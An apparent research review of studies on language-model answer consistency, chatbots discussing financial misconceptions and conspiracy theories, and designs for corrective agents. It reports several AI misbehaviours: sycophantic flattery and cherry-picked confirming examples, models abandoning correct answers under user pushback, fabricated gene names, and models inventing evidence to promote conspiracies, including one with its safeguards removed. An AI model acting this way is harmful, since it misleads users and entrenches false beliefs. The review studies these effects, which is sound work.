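Outside finance, some models repeat their answers much more consistently than others. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, asked eight models 42 questions about matters such as human nature, the source of morality and the purpose of life, ten times each. Two runs of the same model selected different answers 13% of the time on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. The same-model rate was 5% for Claude Opus 5 and 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The order of the options changed with every call, so the prompts were not quite identical. Some questions allowed several answers, and selecting one extra option counted as a difference.

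The same study had models rate 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive on a six-point scale of agreement, a format close to an agreement score. The results varied little between runs, but Lopez-Sola and colleagues report them as averages over at least five statements, which can be steady even when individual ratings vary.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite objections and mark the replies that changed their mind. Each model played the author of a post and judged whether a reply had changed the author's view. Over three runs at a temperature of 0.1, GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict every time for 89.8% of the replies, but MiniMax-M2.5 did so for only 58.5%.

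The share of unanimous answers depends on the number of runs, so the next table gives the results as the chance that two runs disagree. The figures for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 are calculated from the published shares.

| Judgment | Model | Chance that two runs disagree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a business hypothesis is true | GPT-5 mini | 3% to 7% | Cicek and colleagues |
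| Questions about worldviews | Claude Opus 5 | 5% | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
| Questions about worldviews | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21% | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
| Whether a reply changed one's view | GPT-5.5 | 7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Whether a reply changed one's view | MiniMax-M2.5 | 28% | Chen and colleagues |
| Whether a text meets a grading criterion | GPT-5.6 Luna | 13% | Rao and Callison-Burch |

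Security verdicts were less stable in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), which ran each of 26 programming prompts ten times with Claude models. On average, about 81% of a prompt's runs produced its most common verdict. Depending on the model and setup, only 4 to 11 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict in all ten runs. Some of this variation may come from differences in the code under review.

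Overall test scores vary much less, but changes in individual answers can cancel each other out. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on Scrum, a method for managing software projects. Accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points across five runs.

Of these tasks, the business hypotheses are the best guide to the finance test because they are short, general claims that the model must judge without a source, but they are much more obscure than popular beliefs about investing. A model has probably read many arguments for and against picking stocks, but few about a particular effect in advertising. The worldview questions resemble an agreement rating in form but have no accepted correct answers. Grading depends mostly on the text in the prompt, and allocating savings depends on the client.

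As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which current models repeatedly rate common misconceptions without supporting material. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) comes close. It gives models false or misleading scientific claims and runs each prompt three times, but it pairs the claims with evidence, so it tests how models interpret that evidence as well as what they already treat as true.

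Faghih and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 56.6% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 76.3%, which suggests that accuracy has improved since GPT-4o. The researchers minimised randomness and varied the wording, so their study does not show how often either model would reverse its answer if asked the identical question again.

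### Stable answers that are wrong

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four models 30 questions about contracts, such as whether a contract allows someone to copy confidential information, and repeated each request word for word, sending it twelve times in all.

| Model | Same answer all 12 times | Correct all 12 times | Overall accuracy |
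|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 82.5% |
| Jev | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 81.7% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed an answer, but it was wrong on five questions in all twelve runs. GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answer on six questions and was almost as accurate overall. When it gave the same answer in every run, it was right on 22 of 24 questions, a higher rate than Gemini's. With so few questions, these small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

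Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 93 more contracts, where they varied which other questions the model saw and had to answer. Jev gave the same answer every time on 84 questions, the most of the four models, but only 80% of those answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time on 76 questions, and 92% of those answers were correct. Majority votes over repeated calls brought only small and uncertain gains, largely because many errors occurred in every call.

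Consistent answers can be far from correct. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on gene activity and asked them to select 20 genes by fixed criteria. Each model repeated its own selection exactly in all ten runs. Gemini's selection matched the correct list, GPT-5.2's overlapped with it only slightly, and Claude's shared no genes with it. In every run of a related task, Claude listed 20 gene names that did not appear in the table.

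A more consistent model can be less accurate. In the experiment with Reddit arguments, GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent of the eight models across runs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, but it agreed least with the people who wrote the posts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08. GPT-5.5 was less consistent but agreed with them most, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.18. These people were reporting their own change of mind, so the models had to predict a personal reaction, which is harder to get right than a fact.

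Asking several systems may not reveal a stable error either. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) used four systems to search company filings for debt covenants, which are conditions that lenders attach to loans, and to flag those with a numerical threshold. Other language models then read in full a sample of 220 filings in which all four systems had found no threshold, and they found a threshold in 16 of them. The missed cases came from rules that all four systems shared, such as which passages they received and how the prompt defined a threshold.

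## What happens when the model discusses a misconception with someone who holds it

The tests described so far measured a model's answers but not their effect on people. Ross and colleagues also ran three experiments in which GPT-4o talked to people who believed one of the finance misconceptions. Most of the belief disappeared when they told the chatbot to argue against the misconception. But when they told it only to discuss the belief, more than a quarter of the participants became more convinced. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o's unstable position is part of the reason.

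### The procedure and two of the experiments

The participants were American adults in full-time work, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They rated their agreement with the ten misconceptions from -100 to +100, without knowing they were misconceptions. Each person then saw the statement they had rated highest and explained why they found it compelling. In the chatbot conditions, this explanation became the first message of the conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated their statement again.

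Study 1 tested whether a chatbot told to argue against the misconception could change people's minds. Each participant also discussed a neutral opinion, such as "Cats are better pets than dogs", to show how far ratings drop after any conversation. Among the 239 people in the analysis, belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement, or 18 points more after adjusting for the starting ratings. On average, people ended up neutral, with ratings near zero. The change was still there at least ten days later, although only 114 of 278 people returned.

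Study 3 varied how advanced the chatbot's language was. Belief fell by 54 points when the language matched the participant's own estimate of their financial knowledge, by 67 when it was far too advanced (not a statistically significant difference) and by only 26 when it was far too simple. Some of the difference may not come from the language, because the groups contained different people. The simple version always used the lowest of seven levels and the advanced version always used the highest, and participants received one of these only if it was at least three levels from their own. The simple version therefore went only to people at or above the middle level, who had also changed their minds less in Study 1. In addition, the filter for relevant messages kept 44% of the matched group and 80% of the simple-language group.

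### Study 2: correcting a belief or just discussing it

Study 2 compared four conditions. In "Shift", the researchers instructed GPT-4o to "very effectively persuade users to believe the opposite" of the misconception. They gave it the opposite statement and supporting reasons they had collected from finance professors. In "Evaluate", they instructed GPT-4o to discuss the belief, understand why the person held it and "maintain neutrality". The aim was to encourage reflection, "not to change their mind in any particular direction". Both prompts called for replies of four or five sentences that referred to the person's own reasoning.

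The other two conditions had no chatbot. People in the "Self-Articulate" condition wrote out their reasons for holding the belief, while those in the "Distractor" condition defined financial terms. Ross and colleagues counted a person as entrenched if their belief in the misconception rose by at least 5 points.

| Condition | Recruited | Analysed | Change in belief compared with Distractor | Entrenched |
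|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 189 | 144 | -49 points | 8.3% |
| Evaluate | 200 | 198 | +2 points (not significant) | 27.6% |
| Self-Articulate | 198 | 191 | +1 point (not significant) | 19.6% |
| Distractor | 198 | 188 | (reference) | 10.8% |

The changes in the fourth column are relative to the Distractor group, where ratings also fell, by about 10 points for a person with an average starting rating of 56, according to the published regression. This is expected when researchers select each person's highest rating, because an unusually high rating tends to be lower the second time. By the same calculation, the average rating in the Evaluate group fell by about 8 points. Most people in that group did not become more convinced, but a larger share did than in any other group.

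The researchers also removed more participants from Shift than from Evaluate. They required people in the Shift condition to send at least three relevant messages, which excluded 41 of the remaining 185. They applied no such filter to Evaluate, so they kept 76% of the Shift group and 99% of the Evaluate group. People who barely engage with a chatbot may also be hard to persuade, so the filter could have exaggerated the effect of Shift.

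The main correction result would hold despite this problem. Even if the 41 excluded people had changed no more than the Distractor group, the average effect would be about -38 points. The entrenchment rate is less certain. If the excluded people had become entrenched as often as the Evaluate group, the rate for Shift would be about 13% instead of 8%, which is still close to the baseline.

Ross and colleagues justify the filter by saying that only the Shift condition involved a conversation of several turns, which would mean that people in the Evaluate condition received a single reply. However, the Evaluate prompt includes an instruction to answer any questions that follow the chatbot's first response, which suggests a longer exchange. If there was only one reply, the two conditions differed in the amount of conversation as well as its purpose.

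### More entrenchment without a higher average

Evaluate raised the entrenchment rate by 17 percentage points without detectably changing the average belief, and these two results are consistent. If an additional 17% of people each move up by 15 points and everyone else stays the same, the average rises by only 0.17 × 15, or about 2.5 points. The estimated effect on the average was 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from about -4 to +9. A study of this size would often fail to detect an average change smaller than about 10 points.

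For a closer check, the table gives the published results for other definitions of entrenchment. It shows how many more people counted as entrenched under each definition than in the Distractor group, after adjusting for starting belief.

| Minimum rise in belief | Evaluate | Self-Articulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | +22.5 percentage points | +10.2 |
| 5 points | +17.2 | +8.1 |
| 10 points | +12.3 | +5.2 |
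| 20 points | +8.9 | +5.4 |

A person whose belief rises by 12 points meets every threshold up to 12, so adding up the excess across all thresholds gives the extra upward movement per person. For Evaluate, thresholds up to 20 points contribute about 2.7 points, which is close to the estimated change in the average, so the two results are compatible.

The same pattern could also have arisen if the conversation made people's second ratings more variable, so that more people moved up and more moved down. Ross and colleagues report how many people in each condition became at least 5 points more convinced, but not how many became at least 5 points less convinced. If both numbers were higher in the Evaluate group, the chatbot would have made ratings more variable without pushing people towards the misconception. The wide interval around the average is consistent with this explanation.

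### From an unstable score to a stronger belief

Evaluate produced more entrenchment than Self-Articulate, so Ross and colleagues concluded that thinking about one's reasons could not explain all of it. After adjustment, the difference was 9.1 percentage points, though it could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 to 18. Their explanation for it has four steps:

1. GPT-4o has no reliable position on several of the misconceptions, since its agreement scores varied between agreement and disagreement.
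2. Without an instruction to correct the misconception, it may therefore endorse it in some conversations.
3. Even when it does not endorse the misconception, it discusses it without challenging it, which implies that the belief is reasonable.
4. The belief gains legitimacy and becomes stronger than it would through reflection alone.

The second and third steps describe different mechanisms, and only the second depends on unstable scores. A model that scored a misconception at -100 in every call would still leave it unchallenged if its prompt required neutrality. The Evaluate prompt did require neutrality, so the chatbot failed to correct people at least partly because it was following its instructions.

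The prompt also gave the user's rating twice and explained that a positive number meant agreement. This may have influenced the replies, because models can change their answers when they learn what a user thinks. In the stock market test described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became much less consistent when the user mentioned a gut feeling. The agreement scores came from separate calls outside any conversation, so they do not measure the position GPT-4o took after reading a person's rating and reasons. It could have endorsed the misconceptions more often than the scores suggest, or avoided taking a position.

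If endorsement caused the entrenchment, people should have become entrenched more often on topics where GPT-4o's scores were higher. Ross and colleagues do not test this. They adjust for the topic, which raises the estimated effect of Evaluate from 17.2 to 17.8 percentage points. This accounts for some misconceptions being more prone to entrenchment than others in every condition, but it does not show whether the chatbot's effect was larger where its scores were positive.

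The data might be too sparse to show such a link anyway. Across all four conditions, 159 people discussed the statement about better-run companies, but only 10 discussed the one about picking the market's peaks and troughs. If these people were spread evenly, the Evaluate group had about 44 people discussing the first statement and 3 discussing the second. Even with 44 people, an entrenchment rate of 28% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

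Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot adjudicate this mechanism directly" and suggest measuring, after the conversation, how legitimate people think their belief is. If perceived legitimacy explains the effect, this measure should account for the gap between Evaluate and Self-Articulate.

Researchers could test this more directly by marking which of the chatbot's replies in the conversations endorsed the misconception, then comparing entrenchment among people who discussed the same statement. Ideally, they would generate many replies to each person's opening message and show one at random, so that differences between the people could not explain a difference in entrenchment. If people became equally entrenched after endorsing and neutral replies, the unstable scores would not be the cause of the entrenchment.

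*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. It found that models can successfully argue for a conspiracy theory, so an endorsement from GPT-4o could plausibly strengthen a financial misconception. But a chatbot instructed to persuade is a much stronger intervention than one that happens to agree in a few sentences, and people who are unsure may be easier to persuade than those who already believe.

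### Is it the intent or the facts?

Ross and colleagues conclude that a chatbot corrects a misconception only if explicitly instructed to persuade. But besides giving that instruction, Shift supplied the correct position and the professors' reasoning, while Evaluate supplied neither and instructed the model to stay neutral. Any of these differences could have produced the correction.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, separated persuasion from facts in experiments on conspiracy theories. The participants, who all held a conspiracy belief, rated it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to persuade participants with evidence. They instructed a second to give accurate information and explain why particular claims were true or false, without asking it to persuade. They instructed a third to persuade without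 evidence or reasoned argument.

| Instructions to the chatbot | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Persuade with evidence | 10.9 points |
| Inform, without an instruction to persuade | 11.6 points |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

A fall of 11 points on this scale corresponds to 22 on a scale from -100 to +100. Most of the effect disappeared when the facts were removed, but removing the instruction to persuade made no detectable difference. The study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so that instruction may still help somewhat. But these results make it doubtful that corrective intent is necessary, at least when the model can draw on the evidence and is allowed to report it.

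A second experiment, with GPT-5.2, tested whether back-and-forth conversation mattered. Three rounds of conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points on average, a single tailored message by 11.8, and a conversation about an unrelated topic by 1.4. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the conversation's effect. So even if the Evaluate chatbot sent only one reply, that alone probably does not explain why it failed to correct anyone. The lack of facts and the demand for neutrality are more likely reasons.

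Unstable scores would matter most for a chatbot that is instructed to inform people but has no facts in its prompt, because it might give different accounts of what the evidence shows in different conversations. The Shift prompt told GPT-4o which side to take, so its own agreement with the misconception hardly mattered, and the Evaluate prompt told it not to take a side. GPT-4's training evidently covered popular conspiracy theories well enough for it to argue against them. Given its scores, GPT-4o might do worse on the finance misconceptions, but no published experiment has tested this.

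### Models that give way when people disagree

A model can abandon a correct position when the user objects. Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested this in *Certainty robustness* with 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with one correct answer. After a model answered, they replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" without explanation. The table shows how many correct answers became incorrect.

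| Model | Correct at first | Abandoned after "Are you sure?" | Abandoned after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 (1%) | 14 (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 (7%) | 93 (71%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 (54%) | 30 (23%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 (8%) | 14 (19%) |

Whether a model kept its correct answers depended heavily on how the user worded the objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its correct answers when the user expressed doubt but abandoned most of them when the user said it was wrong. GPT-5.2 abandoned more correct answers after mild doubt than after being told it was wrong. The two models started with almost the same number of correct answers, so initial accuracy was a poor predictor of how they would respond to objections.

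Some of the changes may be run-to-run variation. Saadat and Nemzer did not include a neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, which would have shown how many answers change without pressure. But this variation would affect responses to both kinds of objection, so it cannot easily explain the large differences between them.

If a model's answers about finance are equally sensitive, people who hold a misconception could be the least likely to receive a lasting correction, because they have the most reason to object. This applies only if the conversation continues after the model's first answer, and it is unclear whether it did in the Evaluate condition. The participants also gave reasons for their beliefs instead of only contradicting the chatbot.

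An agreement score may not show how easily a model will abandon a claim when someone disputes it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The claim that Oslo is in Norway is more fragile, because it conflicts with another claim the model has not ruled out.

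They measure this fragility by checking whether the model still believes a statement P when it is combined with each other statement x that the model does not reject:

stability of P = share of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t

Here t is the lowest probability among the statements the model believes, and Pr(P given x) is the probability of P if x is true. A stability of 0.9 means that Pr(P given x) stays above t for 90% of the other statements x. The probabilities come from the model's internal activity, not its written answers. Dies and colleagues trained a separate program to estimate from this activity whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither.

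One study tested whether stability predicts behaviour by comparing pairs of statements to which a model assigned about the same probability of being true, but which differed in stability. The researchers challenged each statement three times, as a disagreeing user might, and recorded how much the probability of the model's first judgment changed. They tested 12 open models on three subjects (the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words). In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability changed more on average for the less stable statements.

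The effects were small and often uncertain. The median extra movement per challenge was between 0.011 and 0.026 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations. The test counted movement in either direction, so it does not specifically measure giving way. Even so, it suggests that two misconceptions could both score -60 in isolation, but the model could respond to them differently once a person starts to argue.

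### Chatbots that agree with their users

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tends to agree with or flatter its users, even when they are wrong. Experiments show that a sycophantic chatbot can strengthen its users' beliefs, but it is less clear whether ordinary chatbots are sycophantic enough to do so.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. After short conversations with a chatbot told to validate their views, people held more extreme attitudes and felt more certain of them. A chatbot told to challenge them had the opposite effect. People saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, so they may not notice when a chatbot is reinforcing a mistake.

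The third experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) tested what made the sycophantic chatbot effective. One version supplied facts and another only validated the user. One-sided facts were the main reason that attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the results on conspiracy theories, where facts also caused most of the change in belief, but in the opposite direction. It fits the legitimacy explanation less well, which requires people to become more convinced just because a chatbot takes their belief seriously.

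Two of the experiments also included a chatbot without special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes.

Sycophantic chatbots can also affect how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In the 2025 preprint of the same name, people who discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they had been right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than people who used a non-sycophantic chatbot. The experiment does not show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

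### Stronger beliefs without false statements

A chatbot can strengthen a misconception even if everything it writes is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain this with a person who updates their beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability. After seeing some initial evidence d0, the person tells a chatbot their current hypothesis. The chatbot supplies a new example, d1, and the person updates:

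p(h given d0 and d1) is proportional to p(d1 given h) × p(h given d0)

Learning from examples works well if they are a fair sample of reality. A sycophantic chatbot instead chooses examples that would be typical if the person's hypothesis were true. To a person who doesn't know this, each example seems to be independent support for the hypothesis.

Suppose an investor is undecided between two hypotheses: that shares in better-run companies usually beat the market, or that they do so only half the time. Under the first hypothesis, a randomly chosen well-run company has a 90% chance of having beaten the market. The investor mentions the first hypothesis, and the chatbot names three well-run companies that did beat it. Each example multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. The investor's confidence therefore rises from 50% to 85%, although all three examples are real.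 (These numbers are invented.)

Batista and Griffiths prove that such a chatbot does not move a population of users towards the truth on average. Users become more confident in the hypothesis they started with, whether it is right or wrong.

They then tested the idea on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people in such tasks guess something narrower, such as even numbers that increase by two. In each round, participants stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from GPT-5.1.

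| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fits the rule | 29.5% | -56.8 |
| To contradict the person's hypothesis | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| To confirm the person's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without instructions on how to choose sequences, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's hypotheses. This comes closer than anything in the political experiments to a chatbot entrenching people's beliefs by default. However, people had no outside knowledge to draw on in the number puzzle, and the chatbot had to make up examples instead of reporting facts about the world.

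The result also shows a limit of agreement scores. A model could give "Better-run companies are always better stocks to buy" a score of -80 every time and still list only the successful companies when an investor brings up the claim. To detect this, researchers would have to examine which evidence the model chooses in conversations.

People who know about sycophancy may be partly protected. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who reason by the rules of probability and found that those who knew a chatbot might be sycophantic became certain of something false much less often than those who did not know this. If the chatbot was very sycophantic, the informed users quickly noticed and became sceptical.

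### Ordinary chatbots often pull people back

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against entrenchment by default. They gave about 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks, including dividing money between savings and a fund and forecasting the value of an investment in the S&P 500. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, prompted to imitate a consumer chatbot, while others decided without a chat.

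The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it mentioned supported the person's initial leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between them. This effect did not differ significantly between financial and other tasks. In tasks with a correct answer, the conversation also made people slightly more accurate.

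A second prompt made the chatbot more sycophantic, raising the share of supporting considerations to 77%. Sycophancy reduced the benefit of the conversation, since people no longer moved closer together, but they did not move further apart than people who decided without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 102 other models and found that all were sycophantic, but less so than this version.

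These results probably differ from those in the Evaluate condition because the consumer-style chatbot was free to offer facts and objections. People's choices moved closer together when the chatbot stated more objective facts and raised more arguments against their initial leaning. The Evaluate prompt discouraged such replies, so the increase in entrenchment may be due more to the chatbot having to stay neutral than to how GPT-4o behaves in ordinary use.

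However, a leaning in an unfamiliar task is weaker than a belief someone has chosen to defend. The average in Study 2 may also hide a minority who became more extreme. A closer test would give people the same ten misconceptions and let them talk to a chatbot that has not been instructed to persuade them or stay neutral.

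## Ways to give a corrective agent a steady and correct position

A corrective agent is a model that a developer deploys to talk people out of a misconception. It needs to take the same correct position in every conversation. A developer can write the verdict into the prompt, take a majority vote over several calls, combine the scores for both statements of a pair, lower the temperature, or have the model consult sources and withhold a verdict when its answers conflict. Voting and a lower temperature can make a position steadier, but they don't help when the model usually gives the wrong verdict.

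### A verdict in the prompt

In the Shift condition, Ross and colleagues gave GPT-4o the verdict and the professors' arguments for it, so the chatbot did not depend on GPT-4o's position.

Other researchers have set only the verdict in advance and let the model choose the arguments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory described it and gave their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128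 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading.

The result has held up in other settings. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief in conspiracy theories about health also fell. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that the method worked immediately after the assassination attempts on Donald Trump and the assassination of Charlie Kirk.

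The experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) is the closest parallel to the finance experiments. GPT-4.1 talked to 2,144 Americans about one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The prompt contained the question, the person's answer and an instruction to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold.

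| Beliefs | What the prompt supplied | Fall in belief | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance misconceptions (Ross and colleagues) | Opposite statement and professors' reasons | 49 points out of 200 | 25% |
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | Instruction to argue against the theory | 12.3 and 16.8 points out of 100 | 12% and 17% |
| Economic misconceptions (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Instruction to argue for the economists' view | 1.2 points out of 4 | 30% |

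The table shows that a model can correct people without expert reasons in its prompt. It can't be used to rank the methods, because the scales and starting beliefs differ. The last row is also a before-and-after difference with no control group, so it includes any drop that would have happened anyway. Nobody has tested the finance chatbot with and without the professors' reasons, so it is unclear how much the reasons added. Their main benefit may be that experts have checked them.

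A corrective agent needs to give evidence as well as a verdict. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told one chatbot to make clear that a conspiracy theory was false, but to persuade without using evidence. It had much less effect than the other chatbots. Its conversations contained an average of 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

People also have to trust the source, because distrust can weaken a correction even when the agent's position is steady. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned participants beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, the correction was up to 28% smaller.

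The main drawback of a fixed verdict is that somebody has to write and maintain an entry for each misconception. Ross and colleagues covered ten misconceptions and knew which entry to use because each participant had just rated all ten statements. A deployed agent has to recognise the misconception from a person's own words. If someone writes that they hold dividend stocks because they need the income, an agent that matches this to the dividend entry will argue against a reasonable choice.

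Details in the prompt can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Ross and colleagues' corrective prompt described a scale from 0 to 100, although people had rated the statements from -100 to +100. The sentence is almost identical to one in the conspiracy prompts, where the scale did start at 0. Converting a rating means adding 100 and dividing by two, so the average starting rating of 56 would become 78. The paper does not mention a conversion. Without one, the prompt would have presented a typical believer as close to undecided, and a person who mildly agreed, at +20, as thinking the statement was probably false. Any such error probably did little harm, since the prompt fixed the direction of the argument and included the person's own reasons.

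### When the fixed verdict is wrong

A model can argue for a wrong entry about as persuasively as for a right one. The best evidence is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the study mentioned earlier in which chatbots argued for or against a theory that people were unsure about. The next table shows how far belief moved in the intended direction, on a 0-to-100 scale, and how often the model tried to promote the theory when told to.

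| Model | Arguing against | Arguing for | Tried to argue for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | 97% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 97% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 88% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 94% |

The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence in every row except the third. An honest developer would not do that, so the third row is the best guide to the effect of a mistaken entry. The instruction to be accurate reduced the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two thirds and hardly changed the effect of arguing against one. In some conversations, GPT-4o set out to promote the theory, presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it.

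GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even without that instruction. It tried to promote them in only 21% of conversations and argued against them in 62%, so belief fell by 14 points on average.

These safeguards depend on the model's judgment of what is true, which a fixed verdict is meant to replace. They work well on conspiracy theories because the models usually identify these theories as false. GPT-4o's scores for several finance misconceptions were on both sides of zero, so it would probably catch fewer mistakes in a list of finance verdicts. A model that overrides its instructions could also override a correct entry if it agrees with the misconception.

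The 2024 experiments provide limited evidence in the other direction. About 1.2% of participants, roughly 26 people, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. The same persuasive prompt did not detectably reduce their belief. This sample is too small to show that true beliefs are safe from a mistaken corrective agent.

Accurate claims don't guarantee a sound conclusion either. Among the GPT-4o conversations with the accuracy instruction, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the conspiracy theory by about 5 points. The model could select suggestive facts and omit their context. A developer who checks each sentence of an agent's reply could miss the omitted context.

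The effect of a wrong entry is at least reversible. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims made by the model without safeguards, belief fell by 19 points and ended below where it had started. Developers should therefore record which entry each person received so they can send a correction if it turns out to be wrong.

### Majority voting

If each call gives the right verdict with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of five calls is right with probability

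P = 10p³(1 - p)² + 5p⁴(1 - p) + p⁵

The three terms cover three, four and five right answers. The table gives the results for five calls and for 25.

| One call right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. If a single call is right 70% of the time on six misconceptions and 40% of the time on four others, a majority vote over five calls raises average accuracy from 58% to 63%, but people who hold one of the four get correct answers less often.

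*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports this effect in two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Taking a vote over 64 answers instead of a single answer raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34% to 37%, but lowered its chance of being right on 57% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy rose from 27% to 31%, while the chance of being right fell on 66% of the questions. These are weak models on very hard questions, so voting should hurt a current model on a much smaller share of common misconceptions, but it can still hurt on any misconception the model tends to accept.

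Voting works best when right answers match and wrong answers differ, as in mathematics problems with many possible wrong results. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model were identical 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. But reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14%.

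Only the second effect matters when the model must either agree or disagree, because all wrong answers are then the same. Reasoning can therefore help a vote on a misconception by making the model right more often. Weighting answers by the model's apparent confidence is less promising. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

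Voting separately for every user takes five calls each time and still leaves some disagreement between users. If single calls are right 70% of the time, two users get opposite verdicts 42% of the time from single calls and 27% of the time from majorities of five. It is better to vote once to draft an entry for the list, have an expert check it, and store it in the prompt.

### Asking about both statements

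The half-difference removes a model's lean towards agreeing with both statements of a pair. Imel and Qi give the same repair for probabilities. If q0 is the model's probability for a claim and q1 its probability for the complement, the repaired probability of the claim is

R = (q0 + 1 - q1) / 2

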